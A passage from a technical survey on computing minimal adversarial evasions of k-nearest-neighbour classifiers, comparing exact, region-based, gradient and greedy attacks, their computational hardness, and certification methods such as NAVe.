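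On MNIST, the straight-line attack made changes 24% longer than necessary. Trying ten lines took almost three times as long as the exact algorithm, and the changes were still 18% too long. Solving the programs for only the ten nearest targets matched the optimum to three decimals. Most of the exact algorithm's extra time is spent proving that no other target offers a shorter change.

Screening could work for binary features too, although Barceló and colleagues leave pruning to future work. With k = 1, each target gives a separate covering problem. The number of flips that the nearest guard requires is an immediate lower bound for that target, and the fractional version of the problem often gives a better one. A solver could skip every target whose bound is at least as large as the smallest evasion found so far. Each remaining problem would still be NP-hard, unlike in the Euclidean case.

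### More than one neighbour

*Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* describes an exact attack for any k. For each set of k neighbours that would give another label, the attack finds the input closest to the original that has those neighbours, and it keeps the closest of these inputs.

*Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* applies this search to 1-NN classifiers on nine data sets with two labels, after reducing the images to 25 features. It measures the size of a change by the largest change to any single feature. The best of three earlier attacks needed a change between 1.2 and 2.8 times as large as the exact optimum, depending on the data set. At k = 3 the exact search was too slow, so the paper uses an approximate version that checks only 50 regions.

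Computing the exact optimum soon becomes impractical as k grows, because the number of programs to solve rises so quickly. If each program took a hundredth of a second, an attacker facing 500 targets and 500 guards would need five seconds at k = 1, a week at k = 3 and about 800 years at k = 5.

A mixed-integer solver can avoid trying the choices one at a time. *Nearest Neighbors Counterfactuals* (Magagnini and De Leone, 2025) finds the closest counterfactual for a k-NN by solving an optimisation problem. Barceló and colleagues call its algorithm very similar to their own polynomial-time method. *Counterfactual explanations with the k-Nearest Neighborhood classifier and uncertain data* (Carrizosa, De Leone and Magagnini, 2025) writes the problem as a single mixed-integer program. Two yes/no variables for each stored point record whether it is within the distance of the k-th neighbour and whether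 it is strictly closer than that. Large constants switch the conditions on and off, as in the L1 program.

Carrizosa and colleagues computed optima this way for ten records from the Boston Housing data, which has 506 records and 13 features, with k = 3, 5 and 7. Trying every choice of neighbours at k = 7 would have required solving about 4 × 10¹⁴ programs. They report that solving time doubles as k increases and also depends on the solver's settings.

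Even these optima aren't quite exact. Carrizosa and colleagues also ran a heuristic that starts from a stored point with the wanted label, shifts it at random to find a new set of neighbours, and looks for the closest input that has those neighbours. In 5 of the 30 cases, the average distance it found was up to 0.5% shorter than the reported optimum. No distance can be shorter than the true optimum, so the discrepancy probably comes from numerical tolerances, including the small margin that the program uses to separate near-ties. The heuristic's average was within 1% of the reported optimum in 8 of the 30 cases, and in the worst case it was more than twice as long.

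Carrizosa and colleagues use only the heuristic when the stored values are uncertain, meaning each record is a small box of possible values instead of a point. They consider exact solving too demanding in this case, even for small data sets.

When the optimum is too hard to compute, upper and lower bounds can still narrow it down. Wang and colleagues extend the single-guard lower bound to larger k. The attacker needs m = (k+1)/2 targets and may ignore m − 1 guards. For each target, the method therefore skips the m − 1 guards that force the largest changes and records the size of the change that the next guard forces. The lower bound is the m-th smallest of these values over all targets. The running time doesn't depend on k.

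For telling handwritten 0s from 8s, the average lower bound on attack length was 2.27 at k = 1, and the best attack found without an exact search had length 2.49. The bound fell to 2.23 at k = 3 and 2.18 at k = 9, while the length of the best attack rose to 3.09 and then 3.79. At k = 9, the attack is over 73% longer than the lower bound, and it is unclear from the data whether a shorter attack exists or the bound is too low.

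### What happens when the data grow

The table shows the size of the problem before any pruning, for 100 features and equal numbers of targets and guards.

| Method | What it counts | 500 of each | 5,000 of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamming, k = 1, satisfiability | Constraints for pairs | 250,000 | 25 million |
| Hamming, k = 1, integer program | Yes/no variables | 1,100 | 10,100 |
| Euclidean, k = 1 | Quadratic programs | 500 | 5,000 |
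| Euclidean, k = 3 | Quadratic programs | 62 million | 62 billion |
| Euclidean, k = 5 | Quadratic programs | 2.6 trillion | 2.6 × 10¹⁷ |

These counts are only a rough guide to the running time. The integer program for Hamming distance grows slowly in size, but its solving time can grow exponentially, because each additional yes/no variable can double the number of branches. The Euclidean programs are each easy to solve, and screening removes nearly all of them at k = 1.

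Adding features also affects the two problems unequally. Each new feature adds a continuous variable to the Euclidean problem, which makes every program somewhat larger, but it doubles the number of possible inputs in the Hamming problem. A solver has to rule out most of these inputs without checking them one by one.

With one neighbour and Euclidean distance, exact search is practical on all 60,000 MNIST training images. With one neighbour and Hamming distance, the published experiments stop at about 2,000 stored points. Encoding MNIST for the satisfiability solver would require about 324 million constraints to attack one image, because each of the roughly 6,000 training images in its class must be paired with each of the 54,000 in other classes. With L1 distance and k = 5 or more, exact search often takes more than an hour, even on a few thousand points or fewer. With Euclidean distance,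 mixed-integer programming has handled k as high as 7 on about 500 records.

These limits depend on the software as well as on the problem. Barceló and colleagues wrote their code in Python and expect a lower-level language and pruning to make it faster. A branch-and-bound solver that reaches its time limit can still provide the best evasion found so far and a proven lower bound on the number of changes needed. If the evasion changes 15 features and the bound is 12, it uses at most three more changes than necessary.

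## What do attackers and evaluators use instead of exact search?

When exact search takes too long, attackers and evaluators use heuristics, which look for a small change without proving that no smaller one exists. Any change that produces the wanted label gives an upper bound on the size of the smallest such change, but the bound may be loose. With Euclidean distance and k = 1, researchers can measure how loose it is by comparing it with the exact optimum. For larger k, they have mostly had to compare heuristics with one another.

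A small example shows how the methods differ. Guards sit at 2, 3, 7, 11 and 12 on a number line, targets sit at 4 and 10, and k = 3. The original input is at 5, where the three nearest stored points are 3, 4 and 7, two of them guards. An evasion needs both targets among the three nearest points, which happens only between 6.5 and 7.5, so the shortest evasion is a move of just over 1.5 to the right.

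### Moving in a straight line

The simplest attack picks a destination and moves the input towards it until the label flips, using binary search to find the crossing point.

Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, tested two versions. Their mean attack moves the input toward the average of all the stored points with another label. Their "naive" attack moves it toward the average of a group of (k+1)/2 such targets. The group starts with the nearest target, and the attack repeatedly adds the target closest to the group's average. On the number line, the group is 4 and 10, with an average of 7, so the input crosses into the right region at 6.5, which is optimal. Moving toward the nearest target alone would fail, because an input at 4 has the guards at 2 and 3 among its three nearest points.

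For k = 1, the naive attack searches along the line from the input to each target and keeps the shortest successful move. The shortest evasion doesn't always lie on one of these lines, so the attack can miss it, although Sitawarin and Wagner stated that the attack finds the optimum.

The choice of destination strongly affects how often the attack succeeds. In the 2019 experiments on MNIST, k-NN labelled 95.7% of the unaltered digits correctly. The mean attack cut this to 5.9%, while the naive attack cut it to 78.3%. Successful changes had an average Euclidean length of about 8.6 for both attacks. Both used five steps of binary search, so they located the crossing point only to within about a thirtieth of the line's length. The mean attack's changes are easy to see, since they make the digit look like one from the other class.

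*Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* includes a similar "direct" attack, which moves the input straight towards the centre of the k nearest targets. At k = 1, it beat two other earlier heuristics on eight of the nine data sets, but its changes were always larger than necessary. That comparison measures the size of a change by the largest change to any single feature, which puts a straight-line attack at a disadvantage. The best attack under that measure usually changes many features by the same amount, which moving straight towards a target rarely does.

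### Searching only the nearby regions

The exact attack in *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* searches every region with the label the attacker wants, where a region is a set of inputs that share the same k nearest stored points. The approximate version searches only the regions that contain the 50 targets closest to the original input, so it solves at most 50 convex programs, however large k is.

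At k = 1, the approximate region-based attack matched the optimum to three decimals on five of the nine data sets, and its changes were less than 5% larger than optimal on the other four. At k = 3 nobody computed the optimum, but the best of three earlier attacks needed changes 1.05 to 2.5 times as large as the approximate attack's.

The shortcut becomes riskier as k grows, because many regions contain no target. With k = 3, 500 targets and 500 guards, at most 500 regions contain a target, but about 166 million sets of three stored points could each have their own region, though many don't. Raising the limit of 50 can't help further once it reaches the number of targets.

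On the number line, this attack finds no successful input. The target at 4 lies in the region whose nearest points are 2, 3 and 4, and the target at 10 lies in the one whose nearest points are 10, 11 and 12, and both regions have the guards' label. The only region with the targets' label runs from 6.5 to 7.5, and its only stored point is a guard. The paper argues that every region the attack examines must contain a successful input because it contains a stored point with the wanted label. That holds at k = 1, but at k = 3 a target surrounded by guards gets the guards' label.

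### Replacing the vote with something smooth

Attacks on neural networks usually follow the gradient, which shows how a tiny change to each feature would affect the output. This doesn't work on a k-NN classifier, whose gradient is zero almost everywhere because its output is constant within each region and jumps only at the edges.

Sitawarin and Wagner's 2019 paper uses a smooth approximation of the vote instead of exact search. A stored point votes only if it is within η of the input, where η is the distance from the input to the k-th nearest point. The attack replaces this sharp cut-off with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that falls gradually as distance increases.

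A year later, Sitawarin and Wagner (2020), in *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models*, replaced the sigmoid with a simpler penalty. The attack selects m stored points s₁, …, s_m as guides, usually (k+1)/2 targets and (k+1)/2 guards, and looks for the altered input y that minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max\{w_i(\|s_i-y\|^2-\eta^2)+\Delta,\;0\}+c\,\|y-x\|^2.$$

The weight wᵢ is 1 for a target and −1 for a guard, so a target adds a penalty when it is outside the distance η, and a guard adds one when it is inside. The small constant Δ prevents ties. The last term penalises long moves, and a binary search over c looks for the strongest penalty that still allows the attack to succeed.

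On the number line, the guides are the targets at 4 and 10 and the guards at 3 and 7. The third-nearest point is 2 units from the input, so η² is 4. The target at 10 adds a penalty of 25 − 4 = 21, and the other three guides add almost nothing. The first step therefore moves the input right, towards 6.5.

The input's neighbours change as it moves, so the 2020 version of the attack updates η and the guides every few steps (every 20 in the main experiment), whereas the 2019 version set them once at the start. The 2020 version also runs once from the original input and once from each of the three nearest stored points with another label, then keeps the evasion closest to the original input. Using different starting points helps it avoid getting stuck where every small step makes the penalty worse.

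The penalty still only approximates the vote. It penalises every guard among the guides that is in range, although at k = 3 the attacker can leave one in. On the number line, the guard at 7 is the nearest neighbour of every successful input, so the penalty never reaches zero. The attack therefore runs the real classifier at regular intervals and saves the shortest evasion so far.

Sitawarin and Wagner compared the attacks using a classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 5s, with 1,000 stored images of each digit and all 784 pixels. The times are totals for 100 images.

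| k | Attack | Average Euclidean length | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Region-based, exact | 2.475 | 30 hours |
| 1 | Region-based, approximate | 2.475 | 2 hours |
| 1 | Gradient, 2019 | 3.434 | 1 minute |
| 1 | Gradient, 2020 | 2.748 | 5 minutes |
| 3 | Region-based, approximate | 2.986 | 11 hours |
| 3 | Gradient, 2019 | 3.913 | 1 minute |
| 3 | Gradient, 2020 | 2.967 | 5 minutes |
| 5 | Region-based, approximate | 3.247 | 44 hours |
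| 5 | Gradient, 2019 | 3.976 | 1 minute |
| 5 | Gradient, 2020 | 3.091 | 5 minutes |

For k = 3 and k = 5, the 2020 attack found slightly shorter changes than the approximate region-based attack and took less than 1% of the running time. At k = 1, its changes were 11% longer than the optimum, compared with 39% for the 2019 version. If the 2020 attack's gap from the optimum is similar at k = 3 and k = 5, the region-based attack is missing the best regions there too, but we can't tell from these figures.

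At k = 1, the gradient attack has no real speed advantage over exact search. It took about three seconds per image with 2,000 stored images, which is slower than Wang and colleagues' exact algorithm on the whole of MNIST. The 30 hours in the table are due to a slow method of solving the quadratic programs.

Other researchers have smoothed the vote differently. Li, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *AdvKnn*, train a small neural network to imitate the k-NN's output and then use the network's gradient. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *ASK*, compare average distances instead of counting votes. With two labels and Euclidean distance, the loss that their attacker tries to increase works out as

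$$\log\left(1+e^{(D_{\text{guard}}-D_{\text{target}})/\tau}\right),$$

where D_guard is the input's average distance to a fixed set of nearby guards, D_target is the same for targets, and τ sets the scale. The attack moves away from the guards and towards the targets, without letting any feature move more than a set limit from its original value. With a limit of 60 on pixels that range from 0 to 255, it reduced the accuracy of a 5-NN from 95.5% to 70.5% on MNIST and from 82.3% to 41.2% on Fashion-MNIST. It doesn't search for the smallest change, so these results don't show how close it comes to the optimum.

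### When a neural network supplies the features

Some classifiers apply k-NN to features that a neural network computes from the input. Deep k-NN, for example, looks up neighbours in several of the network's layers and adds up the votes. The boundary between two stored points is flat in feature space but generally curved in pixel space. Region-based attacks need flat boundaries, so they don't work on these classifiers. Gradient attacks still work because the gradient can pass through the network.

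In Sitawarin and Wagner's 2020 tests on MNIST, fooling a plain neural network took an average change of 1.40, and using deep k-NN on the same kind of network raised this to 1.75. A network trained on adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool it) took 2.83 without k-NN, but 2.46 with deep k-NN added. The two figures for networks without k-NN come from a different attack. The 2019 attack had needed larger changes to fool the two deep k-NN versions, 1.99 and 2.68, which made them look harder to fool than they were.

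Later attacks may have narrowed the bounds further. Wang, Chen and colleagues attacked a k-NN that used one layer of an adversarially trained network to classify images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. Their attack reduced its accuracy to 35.1%, compared with 58.9% for AdvKnn and 60.7% for an earlier deep k-NN attack.

### Searching outwards

Sitawarin, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples for k-Nearest Neighbor Classifiers Based on Higher-Order Voronoi Diagrams*, also searched the regions, but in a different order. Their algorithm, GeoAdEx, starts in the region containing the original input and lists its boundaries by distance from that input. It crosses the nearest boundary, adds the new region's boundaries to the list, and repeats. The search stops when the nearest remaining boundary leads to a region with the wanted label. That crossing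 is the shortest evasion because every closer boundary led to a region with the original label.

On the number line, the input at 5 is in a region that runs from 4.5 to 6.5. The boundary at 4.5 is nearer, but below it the three nearest points are 2, 3 and 4, so the label stays the same. The region below 4.5 has no other boundary, so the next one on the list is at 6.5, and crossing it flips the label.

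The full algorithm finds the exact optimum if it has enough time. If it stops early, the distance to the last boundary it took off the list is a lower bound on the smallest change, and the size of the best evasion found so far is an upper bound. Stopping after the first crossing on the number line would give a lower bound of 0.5.

A simpler calculation gives the same 0.5. *Evolutionary Adaptive Metric Learning* (2026) contains a theorem that the k nearest neighbours stay the same as long as

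$$2\kappa\|\delta\| < d_{(k+1)}-d_{(k)},$$

where δ is the change to the input, d₍ₖ₎ is the distance to the k-th nearest stored point, and κ limits how fast distances can change as the input moves. The theorem covers distances learned from data, and for ordinary Euclidean distance κ is 1. On the number line, the third and fourth nearest points are 2 and 3 units away, so no change below 0.5 can affect the vote. The true minimum is three times as large, because the neighbours can change without changing the majority.

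The full version of GeoAdEx is slow even at k = 1. For 100 inputs from a data set with 15,000 stored points, it took 7,450 seconds, while the exact algorithm of Wang and colleagues took 78 seconds. For larger k, the slowest step is finding a region's boundaries. Neighbouring regions differ by one stored point, so with 1,000 stored points and k = 3 the algorithm has to test 2,991 swaps for each region. Sitawarin and colleagues therefore consider only the 20 stored points closest to each of the current three, which leaves at most 180 swaps.

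This approximation can miss boundaries, so the result may not be optimal and the lower bound no longer holds. The evasions are still genuine, because the algorithm checks the final boundary against all the stored points. The experiments for k = 3 and above used the approximation and a limit of 100 seconds per input. They also started from the result of the 2020 gradient attack, which let GeoAdEx ignore any boundary further away than that result.

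The table gives results for k = 3 from Sitawarin and colleagues. Each cell shows the average Euclidean length of the change, then the total time in seconds for 100 inputs.

| Data set (stored points, features) | Gradient, 2020 | Region-based, approximate | Wang and colleagues, approximate | GeoAdEx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian (490, 14) | 0.424; 654 | 0.466; 8 | 0.447; 361 | 0.365; 3,351 |
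| Covtype (2,000, 54) | 0.193; 1,225 | 0.239; 925 | 0.213; 363 | 0.145; 727 |
| Diabetes (568, 8) | 0.106; 465 | 0.139; 9 | 0.116; 128 | 0.079; 1,987 |
| Fourclass (662, 2) | 0.108; 336 | 0.121; 7 | 0.112; 129 | 0.107; 1,424 |
| Gaussian (10,000, 20) | 0.044; 811 | 0.114; 599 | 0.083; 226 | 0.043; 2,525 |
| Letters (15,000, 16) | 0.113; 3,372 | 0.137; 1,555 | 0.122; 259 | 0.109; 4,030 |
| Fashion-MNIST, two classes (12,000, 25) | 0.155; 972 | 0.177; 2,151 | 0.164; 272 | 0.151; 6,427 |

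GeoAdEx found the shortest changes on all seven data sets. Its changes were 14% to 25% shorter than the next best on the first three, and less than 4% shorter on the other four, which is within the margin of error. GeoAdEx again found the shortest changes on all seven at k = 5, but at k = 7 the gradient attack found slightly shorter ones on three of them.

The paper prints the same running times, to the second, for k = 3, 5 and 7, so they may belong to only one of these values. It also describes the gradient attack as always the fastest, but it is never the fastest in this table. Sitawarin and colleagues had adjusted the settings to bring the running times closer together, which may explain that mismatch.

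Even so, the table qualifies the earlier "less than 1%". The region-based attack took 11 hours for images with 784 pixels, but only seven to nine seconds on the three data sets with the fewest stored points, which have at most 14 features. The gradient attack was slower on those three.

GeoAdEx improves more with extra time than the other attacks. On the Australian and Diabetes datasets, with about one second per input, at least one of the other attacks was both faster and better. With more time, GeoAdEx outperformed the others, which hardly improved. Its advantage was greatest where the classes overlapped, because small regions with the label the attacker wants are then more likely to lie close to the input, and the other attacks tend to miss them.

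Since no single attack is best everywhere, an evaluator can run several and keep the shortest evasion for each input. This is common practice for neural networks too. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) uses ensembles of attacks on models that have gradients, and points out that each attack gives only an upper bound on the minimum.

### Choosing features one at a time

Most of these attacks minimise Euclidean length, which favours many small changes over a few large ones, so they don't suit an attacker who can change only a few features. The attack in *ASK* is even less suitable, because each of its steps can change every feature.

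Jia and Gong (2018), in *AttriGuard*, developed a method that does keep the number of changed features small, and used it to protect privacy. In their setting, someone uses a classifier to guess which city a person lives in from the apps that the person has rated. The defender changes a few ratings to mislead the classifier. For each possible city i, the defender looks for a change r that solves

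$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_0 \quad\text{subject to}\quad C(x+r)=i,$$

where ‖r‖₀ is the number of changed ratings and C is the classifier. This is the same problem as evasion with a chosen label.

Ratings are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. At each step, the method calculates how strongly each rating affects the classifier's score for city i and multiplies this by how far the rating can still move in the direction that raises the score. It changes the rating with the largest product and stops when the classifier predicts city i. In the experiments, each step was large enough to take a rating to 0 or 1.

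AttriGuard can also be set to change only existing ratings, add only new ones, or do both. A spammer might face similar limits, such as being able to add words but not remove any. If either of the restricted settings leaves no solution, AttriGuard switches to allowing both kinds of change, which a spammer with a real restriction couldn't do.

Jia and Gong tested the method on 10,000 apps and 25 cities. When any type of change was allowed, it succeeded every time and took an average of 8.7 seconds per user to find changes for all 25 cities against a logistic regression classifier. The version of Carlini and Wagner's attack that aims to change few features took 7,406 seconds and succeeded 75% of the time. Many of its failures came from rounding its answers to valid ratings. An attack designed to limit the largest single change altered far more ratings than either of the other two methods.

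*Raw-Curve Quantum Fingerprints* (2026) uses the same approach to test an authentication system. Its sparse attack changes up to 200 features, one per step, always choosing the feature with the largest gradient. The system relies on Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much the features vary and how they vary together. This distance changes smoothly with the input, so the attack can use its gradient.

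Jia and Gong's method also needs a gradient, and they didn't test it on a k-NN. An attacker could replace the vote with a smooth score, but the obvious score doesn't distinguish changes that fool the classifier from changes that don't. In the ring of five streets, this score is the average distance to the five guards minus the distance to the target. Changing any junction feature raises it by 0.8, whichever others have already changed. So the score is the same for features 1, 3 and 4, which fool the classifier, as for features 1, 2 and 3, which leave the guard of street 4–5 closer than the target. The score also turns positive after two changes, although fooling the classifier takes at least three.

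For binary features and k = 1, the attacker can use the greedy covering method, which has a guarantee and needs no gradient because it uses only the guards that are still ahead. On the ring, an attacker who changes features in numerical order, which the averaged score allows, needs four changes, one more than with the greedy method.

The greedy method can easily accommodate restrictions on which features may change. The attacker removes the forbidden features from each guard's list. To check whether a target is still reachable, the attacker changes every permitted feature in which the original input differs from the target. If a guard is still at least as close to the changed input as the target is, no permitted set of changes will work for that target.

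In the five-word spam example, the spammer had to add one of words 1 and 2 and one of words 3 and 4. If the spammer can't change word 1, adding words 2 and 3 still works, so the minimum is still two changes. If the spammer can't change word 1 or word 2, the guard 00111 stays closer than the target whatever happens to the other three words, so evasion is impossible.

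## Does the hardness protect the classifier?

The hardness causes more trouble for people who test classifiers than for people who attack them. Finding the fewest changes that fool a k-NN is NP-hard, but this doesn't guarantee that attackers can't compute the best attack. Even if they can't, they may not have to settle for a worse one or give up.

### What the attacker needs

A spammer who can change 20 words doesn't need to know that 13 would be enough, because any change within the budget will do if it flips the label. Deciding whether such a change exists is also NP-complete, but for k = 1, copying a legitimate message nearly always flips the label, and the greedy covering method often does so with far fewer changes. The hardness can therefore stop only an attacker whose budget is at least the true minimum but less than a fast method needs. In the town with six streets, the minimum is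 three changes and the greedy method makes four, so only an attacker with a budget of exactly three could be stopped. Brute force can find even that attacker's change when the minimum is small, so NP-hardness doesn't protect a classifier that can be fooled by changing two pixels.

Attackers can also often choose their inputs. A spammer with a thousand versions of an advertisement needs only one that is easy to disguise. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) counts this among the attacker's advantages, since the attacker can work on one input at a time while the defender has to protect a large part of the input space.

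### Worst cases and typical cases

If P and NP differ, every fast method fails on some sets of stored points. A company with a spam filter can't tell from the theorem whether its own data are among them. Barceló and colleagues also solved random cases with hundreds of features exactly and quickly, which isn't encouraging for the company.

Cryptography needs a stronger kind of hardness. In learning parity with noise, someone picks a secret string of bits at random, then publishes many randomly chosen groups of positions and states whether the secret has an odd or even number of 1s in each group. A fraction of these statements are deliberately wrong. Cryptographers believe that recovering the secret is hard for nearly all random choices, so anyone can produce a hard case by choosing at random. A defender can't do the same, because the stored points have to be real examples with sensible labels.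 Nobody has shown that data of this kind make evasion hard.

Marro and Lombardi explain that a result about typical cases would need assumptions about the training data, and that such proofs remain very difficult outside a few special settings. One exception they mention is a 2020 scheme by Garg and colleagues, which accepts an input only if it carries a valid cryptographic signature. An attacker with limited computing power who alters the input can't produce a matching signature. This security comes from the signature and would not follow from the NP-hardness of fooling the underlying classifier.

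### Why the evaluator has the harder job

An evaluator wants to know whether an input is safe, meaning that no change within the budget flips its label. This is the evasion question with the answers swapped, so it is coNP-complete. Every "no" answer has a proof that a computer can check quickly, namely a successful evasion. If every "yes" answer also had a quickly checkable proof, NP and coNP would be the same class, which most complexity theorists doubt. Some safe inputs therefore probably have no quickly checkable proof that they are safe.

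A failed attack does not prove that an input is safe. Suppose an evaluator tests the six-street town with a budget of three and uses the greedy method. The method uses up its budget without flipping the label, so the evaluator reports that the input is safe. The report is wrong, because a different set of three changes flips the label. An attacker loses little when a heuristic fails, since they can try another one, but the evaluator may never learn that the report was wrong.

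Heuristics can still give good estimates. Marro and Lombardi ran seven attacks on small neural networks trained on handwritten digits and small photographs, kept the shortest evasion for each input, and compared it with the exact optimum. The evasions they kept were 2% to 5% longer than the optimum on average, and the error was regular enough that the true distance could be predicted well from them. But they could measure the error only because they had the exact answers, and the figures may not carry over to k-NN. For k-NN at k = 3, a better heuristic has cut the estimated distance by more than half on some data.

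### Certificates for some of the safe inputs

A verification method is sound if it never certifies an unsafe input, and complete if it certifies every safe one. Where evasion is NP-hard, no polynomial-time method can be both unless P = NP, because it would decide whether an input is safe, which is a coNP-complete problem. One option is to use a sound method that leaves some safe inputs uncertified.

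NAVe, a program released in 2023, does this for k-NN using abstract interpretation, a software verification technique that calculates with ranges of values. The attacker may change every feature by up to a set amount. For each stored point, NAVe calculates the range of possible distances to the altered input. If one point's range lies entirely below another's, the first point is closer whatever the attacker does. From these comparisons, NAVe calculates the fewest and the most votes each label can get, and it issues a certificate if only one label can win.

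Comparing ranges of distances can fail to certify a safe input. For example, suppose k = 1, the original input is at 0 on a line, a guard is at 2, a target is at 3, and the attacker can move the input by up to 1. The distance to the guard is then between 1 and 3, and the distance to the target is between 2 and 4. The method can't issue a certificate because these ranges overlap, but the input is safe because the guard is always one unit closer than the target.

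NAVe can avoid this by using zonotopes, which track how two quantities depend on the same unknown. The distances become 2 − y and 3 − y, where y is the altered input, and their difference is always 1. Zonotopes are less precise for squares, so simple ranges occasionally give better results with Euclidean distance. For instance, if the altered input lies between 0 and 2, its squared distance is at most 4 from a guard at 0 and at least 4.41 from a target at 4.1. Ranges are enough to prove that the input is safe, but zonotopes, which approximate each square separately, are not.

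Tests of NAVe on seven data sets used L1 and Euclidean distance and k = 1, 3, 5 and 7. The table shows how far every feature could move, as a share of its full range, while zonotopes still certified more than 80% of the test inputs in all of these settings.

| Largest change to each feature | Data sets |
|---|---|
| 10% | Australian |
| 5% | BreastCancer |
| 3% | Fourclass, Pendigits |
| 0.5% | Diabetes, Letter, Satimage |

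The true share of safe inputs may be higher, since an input without a certificate can still be safe. A certified label can also be wrong. With changes of up to 0.5% on Diabetes, about 80% of inputs keep their label, but only about 60% keep a correct one, because the k-NN makes many mistakes on that data set even when the inputs are unchanged.

These certificates cover small changes to all the features, so they are little use against someone who rewrites a few features completely. When the altered features are categories, such as a person's recorded race, NAVe can try every combination, which gives exact answers but takes exponentially longer as the number of such features grows. This is easy with a single feature. On COMPAS, a data set of criminal defendants, an average of 64.7% of predictions stayed the same whatever race was recorded, while changing that one entry could change the rest.

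When an attacker can change only a limited number of binary features, the lower bound from the fractional covering problem is also a sound but incomplete certificate. A bound above the limit proves that evasion is impossible, but evasion can also be impossible when the bound is at or below the limit.

*Exact Robustness Certification of k-Nearest Neighbors* (Ranzato, Shakeel and Zanella, 2025) presents a sound and complete method. It builds a graph showing which stored points can be closer to the input than which others, and it divides the region of permitted inputs into smaller boxes. A small example shows why dividing helps. Suppose the original input is at (0, 0), a target is at (0, 3) and guards are at (−2, 2) and (2, 2), and the attacker can change only the first feature, by up to 1. The left guard is closer than the target when the first feature is below 0.25, and the right guard is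 closer when it is above −0.25. The target can therefore never be the nearest point, but neither guard is closer than the target over the whole range. If the range is split at 0, one guard is closer than the target throughout each half.

Ranzato and colleagues report that their method certifies significantly more inputs than earlier ones and scales well. This is consistent with the hardness results. With L1 distance and k = 3, for example, a complete method must be slow on some data unless P = NP, but those data may rarely come up.

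### Is defending harder than attacking?

Marro and Lombardi argue that the defender's problem is computationally harder than the attacker's, at least for ReLU networks. An attacker needs an altered input that changes the label, while a defender who trains a network needs parameters for which every input within a given distance of the original keeps its label. Marro and Lombardi prove that the attack is NP-complete and that this kind of training is Σ₂ᴾ-complete, even when the defender protects just one input. Most complexity theorists think that Σ₂ᴾ-complete problems would remain hard even for a computer that could solve any NP problem in a single step.

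The proof uses networks that imitate logical formulas, so it is also about worst cases. Marro and Lombardi expect the gap to matter in practice because the corresponding problems in logic differ greatly in practical difficulty. They also think it is one reason researchers keep breaking new defences.

The argument applies only partly to k-NN. Labelling an input with a k-NN takes polynomial time, so the general theorem places evasion in NP. But the result on training covers ReLU networks and fast classifiers as a whole, and a problem that is hard for a broad class can be easier for one member of it. A k-NN also has no weights to train, so its defender chooses the stored points, the distance and k instead.

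Suppose the defender of a 1-NN wants to protect one spam message by deleting as few stored points as possible. Deleting guards never helps. Whether the attacker can reach a particular target depends only on that target and the guards, so the defender has to delete exactly the targets within reach. To prove that m deletions are too few, it is enough to list m + 1 targets with a successful altered input for each. Deciding whether m deletions are enough is therefore in coNP, like deciding whether an input is safe, so choosing which points to delete adds no extra layer of difficulty.

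The hardness may return when the defender has to protect messages with both labels, because a target for one message is a guard for another. No published theorem seems to settle that case. Deleting points can also make the filter mislabel legitimate messages. In the five-word example, the spammer can reach the only target with two changes, but if the defender deletes that target, the filter labels every message spam.

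Marro and Lombardi also describe a defence called Counter-Attack, which works while the classifier is in use. In a spam filter, it would flag an incoming message if it found an input with a different label within b changes of it. If a spammer has evaded the filter by turning x into y with at most b changes, then x is such an input, so an exact search always catches y. To get past the check, the spammer has to find a message with no spam-labelled input within b changes, which means changing x in more than b places. For ReLU networks and a limited number of extra changes, finding such a message is Σ₂ᴾ-hard, so the attacker faces a harder problem than the defender. Against a 1-NN, a spammer who can make enough changes could just copy a legitimate message that is far from all the spam.

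The defender now has to solve the evasion problem for every message, and will also flag honest messages that lie near the boundary. The problem is NP-hard with Hamming distance but can be solved quickly with Euclidean distance and k = 1, so the defender is better off when the best attack is easy to compute.

### Tree ensembles

Tree ensembles classify an input by adding up the outputs of many decision trees. Evading them is in one respect harder than evading a 1-NN. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether any input gets a given label, whereas an attacker facing a 1-NN can usually copy a target.

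Their proof turns each clause of a 3-SAT formula into a small tree. If the formula has 13 clauses, each tree outputs −13 when the input violates its clause and 1 otherwise. The score is the sum of these outputs, so an input that satisfies every clause scores 13. Any other input scores at most 12 − 13 = −1, so some input gets a positive score exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

Kantchelian and colleagues computed optimal attacks on real tree ensembles anyway, using a mixed-integer solver. The models distinguished handwritten 2s from 6s in 784-pixel images. One was a boosted ensemble of 1,000 trees with a test error of 0.25%, and another was a random forest of 80 trees with a test error of 0.20%. For each of 100 test images, the solver found the smallest change that evaded the model under all four distance measures, including the number of changed pixels.

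The two tree ensembles were the easiest models to fool under every measure of change. They took smaller changes to fool than two linear classifiers did, even though finding the best attack is NP-hard for the ensembles and easy for a linear classifier. An RBF-SVM, a kernel method, appeared to be the hardest to fool, but Kantchelian and colleagues had no exact attack for it. Their figures for it are only upper bounds on the smallest change needed, so a better attack might narrow the gap between it and the other models.

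They also trained a hardened ensemble. In each round of training, they added a copy of every training image with its correct label and up to 28 pixels changed to mislead the current model. The solver was still searching for the optimal attack on this model after a day on a six-core machine, but a long search doesn't show that the optimal attack requires large changes. The best evasions it found within an hour changed more pixels than those for the RBF-SVM, so the hardened model seemed more robust by that measure. But it was easier to fool than the original ensemble under the other three measures of change.

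### Attackers who can't see the stored points

NP-hardness hinders an attacker who knows everything about the classifier but has limited time. A black-box attacker faces a different obstacle, because they can only submit inputs and see the labels. Głuch and Urbanke (2020), in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, count how many queries an attacker needs. Their attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the learning algorithm and the data distribution, but doesn't know which examples the classifier stored.

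Their general bound comes from counting the attacker's possible plans. After q yes/no answers, an attacker can choose among at most 2^q plans for altering inputs. If each plan works for at most one in a million of the possible training sets, the attacker needs at least 20 queries to succeed 90% of the time.

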